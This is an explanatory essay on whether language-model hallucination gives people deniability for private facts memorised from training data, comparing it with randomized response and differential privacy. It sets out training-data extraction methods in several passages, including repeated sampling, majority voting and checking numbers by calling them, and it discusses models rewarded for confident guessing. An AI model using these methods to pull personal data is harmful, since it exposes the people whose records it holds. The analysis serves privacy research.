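# Does hallucination protect private facts from repeated questioning of a language model?

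## How could a false answer hide a true one?

Companies train large language models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, that include phone numbers, birthdays, home addresses and some medical diagnoses. A trained model can reproduce some of these details, but it can also produce false ones of the same kind. Someone who asks for a stranger's phone number may get the real number, a third person's number or a number that belongs to nobody, and the model can word its answer the same way in each case.

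A private fact here means a true statement about an identifiable person that was in the training data. If a model regularly makes numbers up, a person whose real number comes out can say it was made up too. This looks like a sort of accidental privacy. It is plausible for a single answer, but it is much less clear how much protection remains once somebody asks the same question five hundred times, counts the answers and compares the counts with what the model produces for other names.

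### From a prompt to an answer

The text a user types is the prompt. Software cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model uses these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model supplies only these probabilities. A separate rule, the sampling strategy, picks one token. The program adds that token to the text, runs the model on the longer text and repeats until the answer ends. It therefore produces a phone number a few digits at a time, and the number's overall probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces.

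The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Many products instead sample the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a token's probability as e^(y/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary, where y is the token's score and T is the temperature. If the digit 4 is three times as probable as the digit 7 at T = 1, it is nine times as probable at T = 0.5 and about 1.7 times as probable at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

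Two other common settings discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to p. If one digit is nearly certain, top-p sampling may keep only that digit, which removes the randomness at that step. If the model spreads its probability over several digits, the draw remains random.

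Greedy decoding can miss a passage that a model has stored. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, a research model, the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly. The true token after that ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the passage. Had it chosen the true token, every later token of the passage would have ranked first. Top-k sampling, with k at 40 and T at 1, had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage in one try. The false answer therefore hid a true one that asking again with some randomness could uncover.

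### Two origins for the same confident number

A model has memorised a record when training on it has made the model markedly more likely to produce the record's content. Extraction means getting the model to output memorised training data. Kucharavy and colleagues describe how, in 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered valid telephone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an OpenAI model. GPT-2 could also recite 834 digits of pi that had occurred only once in its training text. Users don't always have to ask for a specific detail. Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues write in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) that a request as loose as "please tell me about" followed by a name can bring out memorised personal data.

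Calling an answer "markedly more likely" requires a baseline, which is how often the model would give the same answer if the record had not been in its training data. *SoK*, a survey of memorisation by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), describes the cleanest comparison, which is to train a second model on the same data without the record and ask it the same questions. If the questions recover the detail only from the first model, that model probably memorised the record. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, so they have to estimate the baseline, often by asking about other people or invented names.

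A language model hallucinates when it generates a plausible but false answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates: 3 July or 7 March (it wrote "03-07"), 15 June and 1 January. His real birthday is in autumn. Zhang and colleagues twice gave GPT-4 the same prompt about a deceased professor of medicinal chemistry and got two different accounts, with errors that included the date of death.

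A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that recur across the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after its first stage of training. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since those appear many times. The 20% figure rests on an old statistical method that uses the share of items appearing once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. The result therefore concerns an average and does not imply that a model loses every fact that occurred once. GPT-2's recall of digits of pi suggests that it may keep some.

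Facts that a model has only partly memorized matter most for privacy. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) attributes invented answers either to information missing from the training data or to "underlearned" information, which is present but weakly absorbed. A weakly absorbed phone number may still get a few per cent of the probability while false numbers share the rest. Limited capacity adds more false answers, since *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with too little memory for all the facts will accept many non-facts as facts.

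Later stages of training teach a model, to some extent, to decline when it lacks the information. But developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues cite SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

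### The case for deniability

The strongest form of the argument is that the model gives a phone number for nearly anyone, whether or not the training text contained one, so an answer is not evidence that the number is real. A false number has the same length as a real one, a believable area code and equally confident phrasing. Most of the numbers the model gives for private people are false, so somebody with a single answer should consider it probably wrong, and a person confronted with it can truthfully reply that these systems often make up numbers. Hartmann and colleagues point out that even a correct answer does not reveal whether memory, reasoning or hallucination produced it.

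The idea that false answers could hide a true one has some merit. Randomized response, a survey method in which respondents deliberately give some random answers, protects them through a mixture of true and false answers that looks much like a model's. Hayes and colleagues similarly describe the answers to n questions as an "n-sized anonymity set", a set of n data points that can conceal the true training example.

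The argument for deniability applies mainly to people who do not already know the truth. Hartmann and colleagues note that a model is unlikely to hallucinate the right value of a personal identifier, such as a social security number. The same is true of phone numbers, because there are ten million seven-digit strings and a random guess will seldom match the right one. Anyone who already has the real number and sees the model produce it therefore has good evidence of memorisation. A stranger who sees the same output lacks that evidence because they cannot tell that the number is right.

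The argument also relies on most answers being false, but that alone doesn't protect anyone. Plausible deniability here means that an answer would have been about as likely if the private fact were different or absent. A model can answer wrongly nine times out of ten and still not provide this deniability. If one specific seven-digit number appears in every tenth answer, a memorised record is the obvious explanation, though not the only possible one.

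Finally, false answers can hide a true one only if the model hallucinates, a fault that developers are trying to fix. If a model gave numbers only when it had them, each number would be more believable. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix on four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), in which the model generates two independent answers and abstains unless it judges them consistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which lowers their scores on accuracy tests and may slow the fix's adoption. For a person whose number is in the training data, this kind of filter would remove many of the false numbers that hide the true one and tend to leave the answers that repeat.

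### Turning up and being recognisable

An attacker who questions a model repeatedly faces two problems, coverage and selection. Coverage is the chance that the true value appears at least once in n answers. Selection is picking the true value out of the answers collected. Asking more questions never lowers coverage and can raise it, but it does not necessarily make selection easier, because each new answer may add another false candidate. For example, an attacker who has collected two hundred phone numbers, one of them correct, still has to work out which one it is.

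Experiments on extraction often measure coverage, which is whether the target text appears anywhere among the outputs. Hayes and colleagues, for example, propose counting an extraction as successful when the target appears at least once in n tries with some chosen probability. Researchers can recognise the target because they have the training data, but an attacker usually doesn't. So a high success rate by this measure doesn't show whether an attacker would know which output to believe.

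False answers matter little when the attacker can check each answer. Hayes and colleagues observe that attackers can verify many sensitive strings, such as phone numbers and credit card numbers, by outside means, so success after several attempts can be as damaging as success on the first. An attacker willing to dial every phone number the model gives only needs the true one to be among them. A diagnosis or a sexual orientation usually can't be checked this way, so the attacker has to choose from the answers alone, for instance by taking the most frequent answer (voting) or by comparing each answer's frequency with its baseline.

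The attacker's doubt also differs from the person's ability to deny the fact. An attacker who has narrowed the list to three phone numbers can end the doubt by calling them until the right person answers. That person could still tell someone who saw only the model's output that it proves nothing, and might be believed. By contrast, an employer who reads that an applicant probably has a chronic illness may remain unsure and quietly choose someone else, so the applicant never gets the chance to deny it.

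### Three invented cases

The following three cases test the argument using invented figures. Each percentage is a long-run share of answers when someone repeatedly asks the model the same question, with sampling on and a new conversation each time. The attacker sees only the text of the answers and does not know the truth in advance.

| Case | Question | Answers about this person | For comparison |
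|---|---|---|---|
| A | Seven-digit phone number | True number 10%; strongest false candidate 5%; the rest scattered | – |
| B | Seven-digit phone number | True number 2%; a stock false number 8%; the rest scattered | The stock number also comes up for other names |
| C | Health attribute, yes or no | "Yes" 60%; "no" 40% | "Yes" 55% for comparable names |

In Case A, nine answers in ten are false, which favours the deniability argument. But the false answers vary so much that none comes up as often as the true number. Hallucination behaves this way when a model has nothing definite to draw on. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated generations, much like the three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3.

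In case B, one of the false answers is a number the model produces for many people, and it comes up four times as often as the true one. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), published in the press in November, describes a loosely similar real case. Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, got at least eight messages or calls between August and October from strangers looking for, among others, an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. Where Fernando could find out the source of the number, it was mostly Google's Gemini Flash and in one case ChatGPT. The parallel is loose because his number recurred across different questions, not across repetitions of one. Still, anyone who took recurrence as a sign of truth would have called the wrong person.

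Training can also lead a model to memorise a false answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examines the written reasoning that models produce during the later stages of training. On two sets of reading and trivia questions, up to 55% of the sentences in reasoning that reached a correct answer were hallucinations. The models memorised these well enough to choose them afterwards in multiple-choice questions, even when they could abstain. The questions were not about private facts such as phone numbers, but the result shows how a model could come to give the same invented answer repeatedly.

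In Case C, there are only two possible answers, and both turn up within a few questions, so the attacker learns nothing from coverage. The only evidence is the five-point gap between this person and the comparison group. A record in the training data could have caused that gap, but so could the name itself. Hartmann and colleagues note that language models often appear to guess a person's nationality from a name, and a guess about health could draw on similar cues to age or origin. The comparison names are meant to control for this effect, but they do so only to the extent that they are comparable.

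## What does randomized response promise, and does a language model keep the promise?

Randomized response is the clearest case in which false answers do protect people, so it gives a standard for judging hallucination. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, where some people refuse to answer and others lie. Each person belongs to group A or group B and gets a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group.

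If p is 0.75, a member of group A says "yes" with probability 0.75 and a member of group B with probability 0.25. A "yes" therefore doesn't establish which group someone belongs to, but the interviewer can still estimate the size of group A. If 35% of a large sample says "yes", the estimate is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 20%. Because of the noise, the survey needs a larger sample. Warner calculated that when half the population belongs to A, about 400 people with spinners give the same precision as 100 people who answer directly and honestly.

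Computer scientists usually describe the method with two coins, as in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016). The respondent flips the first coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips a second coin and answers "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. The probability of a "yes" is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 if the true answer is "yes", and 0.25 if the true answer is "no", since that requires two heads. Warner's spinner gives the same probabilities when set to 0.75.

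### What a single "yes" reveals

A person for whom "yes" is true is three times as likely to say it as a person for whom it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and its natural logarithm, about 1.10, is the survey's epsilon. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) gives the general definition, which compares the probabilities of the same output under two datasets that differ in one individual's record. A randomised procedure satisfies differential privacy with a given epsilon if the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities never exceeds epsilon, for any output and any such pair of datasets. Either probability can be the numerator, so the same limit applies whether the record makes an output rarer or more common.

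By Bayes' rule, the odds after an answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. *Randomized response, privacy, and Bayes theorem* (2017) applies this to a professor who asks students whether they cheated. If the professor initially thinks the probability that a student cheated is p, it becomes 3p / (2p + 1) after a "yes" and p / (3 − 2p) after a "no". A probability of 10% rises to 25% or falls to 3.6%. The largest rise, in percentage points, is from 36.6% to 63.4%.

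So even a properly randomised answer is evidence, and a "yes" makes the professor more suspicious of the student. The method guarantees only that one answer can't multiply or divide the odds by more than three, whatever the professor knew beforehand. It doesn't limit how sure the professor can become. A professor who was already 60% sure will be 82% sure after a "yes".

The designer can strengthen or weaken the protection by changing how often people answer at random. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* considers raising the share of random answers from 50% to 75%, or lowering it to 25%. The same arithmetic as before gives an epsilon of 0.51 at 75% and 1.95 at 25%.

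### From two answers to ten million

A phone number has far more than two possible values. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) describes randomized response for k values. The respondent reports the truth with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) and each false value with probability 1 / (e^ε + k − 1). The true value is e^ε times as likely to be reported as any one false value. With k = 2 and ε = ln 3, the probabilities are the same as in the coin survey.

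The middle column shows how often an answer may be true if the protection is the same as in the coin survey. The right-hand column shows the size of the log ratio if 10% of answers are true and the false ones are spread evenly over the remaining values.

| Possible values | True answers if epsilon is ln 3 | Log ratio if 10% of answers are true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 25% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.7 |
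| 10,000,000 | 0.00003% | 13.9 |

In every row of the right-hand column, 90% of answers are false, but the log ratio ranges from 0 to 13.9 depending on the number of possible values. With ten values, an answer that is right 10% of the time is a blind guess and reveals nothing. With two values, an answer that is wrong 90% of the time reveals a lot, because the listener can reverse it. Warner likewise noted that telling the truth 0.2 of the time is equivalent to telling it 0.8 of the time. With ten million values, the true one comes up about a million times as often as any particular false one.

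A model can therefore give mostly false answers and still have a large epsilon. To give a seven-digit phone number the same protection that two coin flips give a "yes", a model could return the true number in only about three of every ten million answers.

### Four conditions, and how a model does on them

Answers that merely look random do not protect anyone. *Differentially Private Sampling from Distributions* (2022) mentions an algorithm that outputs the first record in its input. If the records are random draws from a population, the output has exactly the same distribution as the population, but it is still a real person's record.

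Randomized response avoids this because it meets four conditions. The designer knows how strong the noise is, every answer is possible whatever the truth is, each answer is reasonably likely even from someone without the secret, and each person answers only once about each secret.

In Warner's randomized response, the strength of the noise is known because the surveyor sets the spinner's odds before the first interview. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, likewise define the privacy guarantee over random choices that the data holder controls. The developer of a language model controls the temperature, but the probability that the model outputs a particular person's number also depends on what it learned in training, which varies from one record to the next.

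*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The data included student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. Memorisation kept growing long after the models had stopped improving on held-out text, and it was stronger with small datasets and high learning rates. Stopping training early removed much of the memorisation but helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details inside otherwise predictable text, which describes most phone numbers.

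One of their tests suggests why. Each invented applicant had a "portal number" that followed from other details in the application by an unstated rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorised almost nothing. When it was too hard to learn, they could predict the numbers only by tying each one to its applicant's name and ID. Phone numbers, like birthdays, follow no rule that a model could learn instead of memorising them.

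One can reasonably argue that sampling supplies the noise anyway. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) observes that drawing a word at temperature T is a case of the exponential mechanism, a standard differentially private method, with an epsilon of 2Δ/T per word. Here Δ is the most that any word's score can change when the protected input changes. The math is correct, but the guarantee can be very weak. If scores can change by 5 and T is 1, epsilon is 10 per word, which allows a word to be about 22,000 times as likely under one input as under another, and the total epsilon grows with the length of the answer. *DP-MLM* (2024) adds that the guarantee holds only if the scores are bounded.

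The methods in both papers protect text that a user gives the model to rewrite, rather than the model's training data. To apply the argument to training data, a developer would need to limit how far one person's record can shift the model's scores, which ordinary training doesn't do.

Randomized response requires every answer to be possible whatever the truth is. A language model meets this requirement in theory, because it gives some positive probability to any sequence of words. *Differentially Private Distributed Learning for Language Modeling Tasks* (2017) relies on this property to treat text generation itself as the privacy mechanism. Top-k and top-p sampling remove the property by discarding unlikely tokens. If a number can appear only when the person's record was in the training data, its probability without the record is zero, and no finite epsilon can bound the ratio of the two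 probabilities. *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022) proposes mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which guarantees every token a minimum probability that ordinary sampling does not.

**Deniability requires an answer that is likely enough without the secret.** In the coin survey, a "yes" is deniable because a quarter of the people with nothing to hide also say "yes". A model that never learned a particular seven-digit number has no comparable chance of producing it, so long numbers lose most of this deniability.

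In Case A from the previous section, the model gives the person's true number in 10% of its answers, while a blind guess would produce it with probability 10^-7. The ratio is a million, and its natural logarithm is about 13.8. (The table has 13.9 because it compares the true number with one false number's share of the remaining 90%.) Someone who starts with no idea of the number gives every candidate one chance in ten million. After one answer, the number the model gave has one chance in ten. The argument for deniability is correct that this number is still probably wrong, but a single question has made it about a million times more likely to be true.

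In Case C, by contrast, the model answers "yes" to the health question 60% of the time for this person and 55% of the time for comparable names. We assume for now that the model would also have answered "yes" 55% of the time for this person without the record. The log ratio is ln(0.60/0.55), about 0.09, for "yes" and ln(0.45/0.40), about 0.12, for "no". The larger ratio is the one that counts. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the record was in the training data would move to 52% after a "yes" and to 47% after a "no".

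The coin survey compares a true "yes" with a true "no" rather than with a missing record, so it might be fairer to compare against a record that states the opposite. If such a record had lowered "yes" to 50%, the largest log ratio would be ln(0.50/0.40), or 0.22, still well below the coins' 1.10.

Attributes with few possible values get this protection because a model gives each value fairly often anyway. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, Stout (2026) argues that hallucination is not evidence of memorisation, using the example of a model stating that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago. A model could produce that sentence without any record of such a man because the name and profession are common and the city is large. But chance would be a poor explanation if the model had also given John Doe's correct phone number.

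Warner's respondents each spin the spinner once and give one answer, but a chatbot's users can ask again, and the evidence from separate answers can add up. Case A fails even without repetition, because a single answer has a log ratio of 13.8.

### The model that never saw the record

All these ratios depend on the baseline, and ten million equally likely numbers are only a stand-in for a model trained without the person's record. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that what counts as memorisation depends on the baseline too. If the baseline is uniform guessing, anything a model has learned counts as memorisation, including which numbers exist in a given town.

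Suppose a model without the record had learned the three digits that start every number in the person's town. It would then be guessing among 10,000 numbers, and the log ratio in Case A would fall from 13.8 to ln(1,000), about 6.9. For the ratio to fall to the level of the coin survey, the model without the record would have to give the true number in about one answer in thirty. This could happen if the number also appeared in other people's records, for example because a relative shares the line.

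"Without the record" must also mean without any copy of it. If five web pages list the number, removing only one may change very little, so the comparison would make a badly exposed person look safe. Similarly, Ligett states that a differential privacy guarantee of epsilon for one record weakens to five times epsilon for a group of five.

An older way to measure disclosure compares what an attacker knows after a release with what the attacker knew before it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this a prior-to-posterior comparison. It counts everything people learn from a dataset as disclosure, including general facts. Dwork and Roth use the example of a smoker whose insurer reads a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The smoker's premium may rise, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so differential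 privacy doesn't count this as a leak of his information. Similarly, an attacker may learn from Case C that people with a certain kind of name get "yes" 55% of the time. That may be unwelcome, and it may be prejudice, but only the shift from 55% to 60% could come from this person's record.

Researchers call the with-and-without comparison counterfactual memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it as the difference between models' average performance on an example when their training data contained it and when it didn't. Each average covers many models trained on random subsets of the data. Nobody can observe how a model trained on a record would have behaved without it, so *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) treats memorisation as a causal effect.

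For deniability, the ratio between two probabilities is a better guide than the difference, because the ratio determines how far one answer should move an observer's odds. The chance of producing the value differs by ten percentage points in Case A and five in Case C, so by subtraction the phone number looks about twice as exposed as the diagnosis. The ratio is a million for the phone number and roughly 1.1 for the diagnosis.

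Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, made such a comparison on a small model that predicts the next word. They trained it on Reddit posts and found 3,757 word sequences that it predicted correctly at every step and that only one user had written. They then trained a second model without any posts by the users who wrote those sequences, and compared how well the two models predicted them. Their "leakage epsilon" is the largest log ratio they found, which was 17.75 overall. Because bots had posted some sentences thousands of times, they also measured it among sequences that did not repeat, where it was 4.60.

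A third model, trained only on Google News, correctly predicted 159 sequences that were unique to one Reddit user. A model can therefore predict some of a person's text without having memorized it, and the only way to tell how much is to compare it with a model that wasn't trained on that person's text.

The same study reports leakage epsilons between 0.29 and 1.33 for models trained with differential privacy, which Inan and colleagues consider reasonable plausible deniability. The study computes these values from perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is normally an average per token, so they are not on the same scale as the coin survey's 1.10. A ten-token sequence with an average log ratio of 1.33 per token has a total of 13.3, nearly as much as the phone number in Case A. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give the general rule that if every token's log ratio stays below ε, a passage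 of L tokens can still be up to e^(Lε) times as likely as it is under the reference model.

Epsilon is also a worst case over everyone in the data, whereas the 0.12 in Case C describes one person and one question. The same model might protect Case C's person well and Case A's person hardly at all. Dwork and Roth discuss the argument that a method is good enough if it exposes "just a few" people. They accept that a society might weigh harms and benefits this way, but warn that the unusual people such a method exposes may be the ones who most need privacy.

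### Other people who could explain the answer

Deniability can also come from the number of real records that could have produced an output. Bindschaedler, Shokri and Gunter (2017), in *Plausible Deniability for Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis*, study programs that turn a real record, called the seed, into a similar artificial one. An artificial record has (k, γ)-plausible deniability if at least k real records, including the seed, could have produced it with probabilities within a factor of γ of each other. (Here k counts records, whereas in randomized response it counts possible values.) With k = 50 and γ = 2, at least 49 other people's records could have produced the same output, and none of the 50 is more than twice as likely as another to produce it.

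The program checks this before it releases anything. It picks a seed, generates a candidate, counts the records that could plausibly have produced it, and discards the candidate if there are too few. It doesn't have to add noise to the data, which helps when noise would ruin the result.

Under this definition, deniability requires alternative sources, meaning other people's records that could have led the model to give the same output. In Case A the model might have given many other numbers, but hardly anyone else's record would lead it to give this number in a tenth of its answers. The "anonymity set" of n answers that Hayes and colleagues describe therefore hides a phone number only while the attacker can't tell the answers apart. In Case C, a great many people's records would be consistent with a "yes" about 55 or 60% of the time, so the answer would easily pass a test that counts alternative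 sources.

The check itself can leak a little, because a candidate that passes reveals that enough plausible sources exist, and one person's record might have made the difference. Bindschaedler and colleagues limit this leak by adding random noise to the threshold k. They prove that the procedure then satisfies differential privacy with ε = ε₀ + ln(1 + γ/t) and a failure probability δ = e^(−ε₀(k − t)), where ε₀ sets the amount of noise and t is any whole number from 1 to k − 1. With k = 50, γ = 2, ε₀ = 1 and t = 30, epsilon is about 1.06 and delta is about two in a billion. For each record released, this is roughly the same protection as the two coins give.

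The guarantee covers only the seed records. The data used to build the generating program needs separate protection, so Bindschaedler and colleagues add differential privacy to that step as well. An ordinary chatbot has no seed records, so the private facts at issue are all in its training data. It also answers without first counting how many other people's records could have produced the same answer.

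## How quickly do repeated questions use up the protection?

The coin survey protects someone who answers once, but less so if the interviewer repeats the question every day and the respondent flips new coins each time. Each "yes" triples the odds that the true answer is "yes", so two of them multiply the odds by nine and three by 27.

### Adding up the losses

Steinke (2022) derives the rule for combining such answers, called basic composition, in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. If a procedure uses fresh randomness for each of n answers, the probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. This holds both with and without the person's record, so the likelihood ratio of the series is the product of the n separate ratios. Each ratio is at most e^ε, so the product is at most e^(nε), and the privacy loss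 of n answers is at most nε.

*Composition Theorems* (Roth, 2011) proves the same limit for an attacker who picks each question after reading the earlier answers. The ratio for each answer, given everything that came before it, still can't exceed e^ε, and the proof multiplies these ratios. The limit also applies to questions put to different databases that contain the same person's data.

For eleven answers in the coin survey, the limit is 11 × 1.10, or about 12.1, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3^11 = 177,147. The series reaches this limit only if all eleven answers agree, which happens about 4.2% of the time. A more typical series has eight true answers and three false ones. The three false answers cancel three true ones, leaving a ratio of 3^5 = 243, which is enough to raise an observer's confidence in the true answer from 50% to 99.6%.

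The attacker can skip this arithmetic and believe the majority answer. Each answer is false with probability 0.25, and the majority of eleven is wrong only if at least six are false.

| Answers with fresh coins | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 10.4% |
| 11 | 3.4% |
| 21 | 0.6% |

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) extends the example to 100 answers, which remove the deniability that a single answer gave the respondent. If 75 of the answers are "yes", which is the average for a person whose true answer is "yes", the chance that the truth is "no" is 1.39 × 10^-24, assuming that both were equally likely beforehand.

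### A lower limit that can occasionally fail

Steinke points out that the series of answers that reach the nε limit are very rare. Advanced composition makes use of this by allowing the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ'. Roth credits the result to a 2010 paper by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan and gives the new limit as

ε√(2n ln(1/δ')) + nε(e^ε − 1).

The second term covers the average loss. Some answers point towards the truth and others away from it, so the average loss per answer is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is much less than ε when ε is small. The first term allows for random variation around that average. This variation partly cancels out over many answers, so the term grows with the square root of n.

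Case C, the yes-or-no health question, had a largest log ratio of 0.12. If this were a guaranteed epsilon for every answer, basic composition would give a total epsilon of 100 × 0.12 = 12 after the question was asked 100 times. Advanced composition, with δ' at 10^-5, would give 5.76 + 1.53, or about 7.3.

Later work lowered the limit further. *Composition Basics* (Steinke, 2022) replaces the second term with nε²/2, which brings the total to about 6.5. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) finds the exact limit, about 5.3 for these figures, and constructs a procedure that reaches it.

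| Rule | Limit on the log ratio after 100 answers | As a likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 12 | 163,000 |
| Advanced composition | 7.3 | 1,500 |
| Advanced composition, sharper formula | 6.5 | 650 |
| Exact limit | 5.3 | 200 |

The advanced formula is sometimes worse than basic composition. With Case C's figures, it gives a smaller number than nε only from the 31st answer onwards. For eleven answers in the coin survey, it gives about 42, against 12.1 from basic composition, because ε is too large for the advanced formula to help.

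The slow growth doesn't last either. Epsilon increases roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as Smith (2025) describes in *Advanced Composition*, but only while the first term dominates. In Case C, the second term, which grows in direct proportion to n, overtakes the first after about 1,400 answers. A designer who expects more questions therefore has to add more noise to each answer. Dwork and Roth call this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy".

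### What an attack actually achieves

All these figures are upper limits on leakage, and only an attack can show whether anyone reaches them. Kairouz and colleagues describe the attacker as choosing between two hypotheses, such as "the record was in the data" and "it was not". The attacker can make two mistakes, a false alarm or a missed detection. Under differential privacy with no failure probability, the chance of either mistake plus e^ε times the chance of the other must be at least 1, so the attacker can't make both very small.

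For eleven answers in the coin survey, basic composition would allow an attacker to make each kind of error as rarely as once in 177,000 attempts. Going with the majority answer gives the wrong result 3.4% of the time, whichever answer is true. The exact formula of Kairouz and colleagues also gives 3.4% when the two error rates are equal, so the majority attack reaches the exact limit and no other way of reading the answers could do better. The same limit applies to attacks on any other method that gives eleven answers with the same epsilon.

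In Case C, an observer learns far less than the limit allows. A hundred answers with the expected split of 60 "yes" and 40 "no" have a log ratio of 60 × 0.087 − 40 × 0.118, or about 0.5. This moves an observer who began at 50% to 62%, whereas the exact limit of 5.3 would allow more than 99%. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the log ratio is about 5 and the observer passes 99%. The observer therefore needs roughly a thousand questions, and a baseline of exactly 55%, to learn what a few questions reveal in the coin survey.

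So multiplying an epsilon by the number of questions doesn't measure how much anyone has learned. The theorems also require a guaranteed epsilon for each answer, which an ordinary chatbot lacks. We can use composition to certify a system that adds known noise and limits the number of questions, but for a chatbot it mainly helps explain why protection that looks adequate for one answer may be useless after a thousand.

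### Noise that repetition cannot remove

The majority attack works because the noise is fresh: the respondent flips new coins each morning. If the respondent flipped them once, wrote the result down and read it out on every later visit, the noise would be fixed and the interviewer would learn nothing after the first day.

Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, describe an employer who asks a health insurer how many employees have submitted claims for a certain condition. The insurer adds random noise to the count. If the insurer draws new noise for each answer, the employer can repeat the question and average the noise away. The insurer can prevent this by returning the same noisy count every time.

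RAPPOR, which Erlingsson and colleagues developed at Google, applies this idea to randomized response. Google used it in Chrome to learn which homepages users had, partly to detect malicious software that changes the setting. About 14 million users who had agreed to send statistics reported each day. With traditional randomized response, these repeated reports would have exposed anyone whose homepage stayed the same for long.

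For a yes-or-no fact, the browser first draws a random answer, which in one setting is true with probability 0.75, as in the coin survey. It stores that answer and always uses it in place of the truth. Each report then adds a second layer of noise. For example, the browser might report "yes" 75% of the time if the stored answer is "yes" and 50% of the time if it is "no". Without this second layer, the stored answer would never vary and could be used to track the user.

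Somebody who collects enough reports can average away the second layer and learn the stored answer with near certainty. But the stored answer is false a quarter of the time, and more reports can't correct it. With these settings, a single report has a log ratio of at most 0.34. This limit rises with more reports but never exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10. Google can still estimate how common a homepage is, because different users' stored answers are independent and their errors average out across many users.

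The protection depends on each person having only one stored answer per secret. Erlingsson and colleagues note that people use several accounts and devices, each of which may draw its own answer. If an attacker can link eleven of them to the same person, the majority attack again has an error of 3.4%. Facts that change predictably also weaken the protection. A user who reports their age in days has a new true value every day, so the browser draws a new permanent answer every day, and each answer is evidence about the same date of birth.

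### Which kind of noise a language model has

A language model has something like both layers. The program draws new tokens for every answer, so an attacker can average away the sampling noise. The errors stored in the weights (the numbers set by training) are fixed. If training left the model with a tendency to give a wrong number for someone, asking again does not change that tendency.

Fresh noise gives little protection in practice because an attacker can repeat a question many times quickly. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024) note in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* that in September 2024 OpenAI's lowest paid tier allowed 500 queries a minute to GPT-4. At that rate, the 500 repetitions imagined at the start would have taken one minute. If an answer's true share is 10%, 500 repetitions would usually estimate it to within about 2.6 percentage points, and 10,000 to within 0.6. If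 the provider also reveals token probabilities, the attacker may need hardly any samples.

Even unlimited sampling can reveal only a limited amount about the training data. If an attacker had a complete list of the possible answers to one prompt, with the exact probability of each, they could produce as many sample answers as they liked with a random number generator, without using the model. The model's real answers to that prompt therefore can't contain any information about the training data that the list doesn't. This is an example of what Kairouz and colleagues call the data processing inequality, under which processing an output further can't make two datasets easier to tell apart.

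So asking one prompt forever reveals that prompt's output distribution and nothing further. In Case B the attacker would learn that one phone number has a share of exactly 8% and another exactly 2%, but not that the 2% number is the true one. (How often the most frequent answer is right with many possible values is a separate question.)

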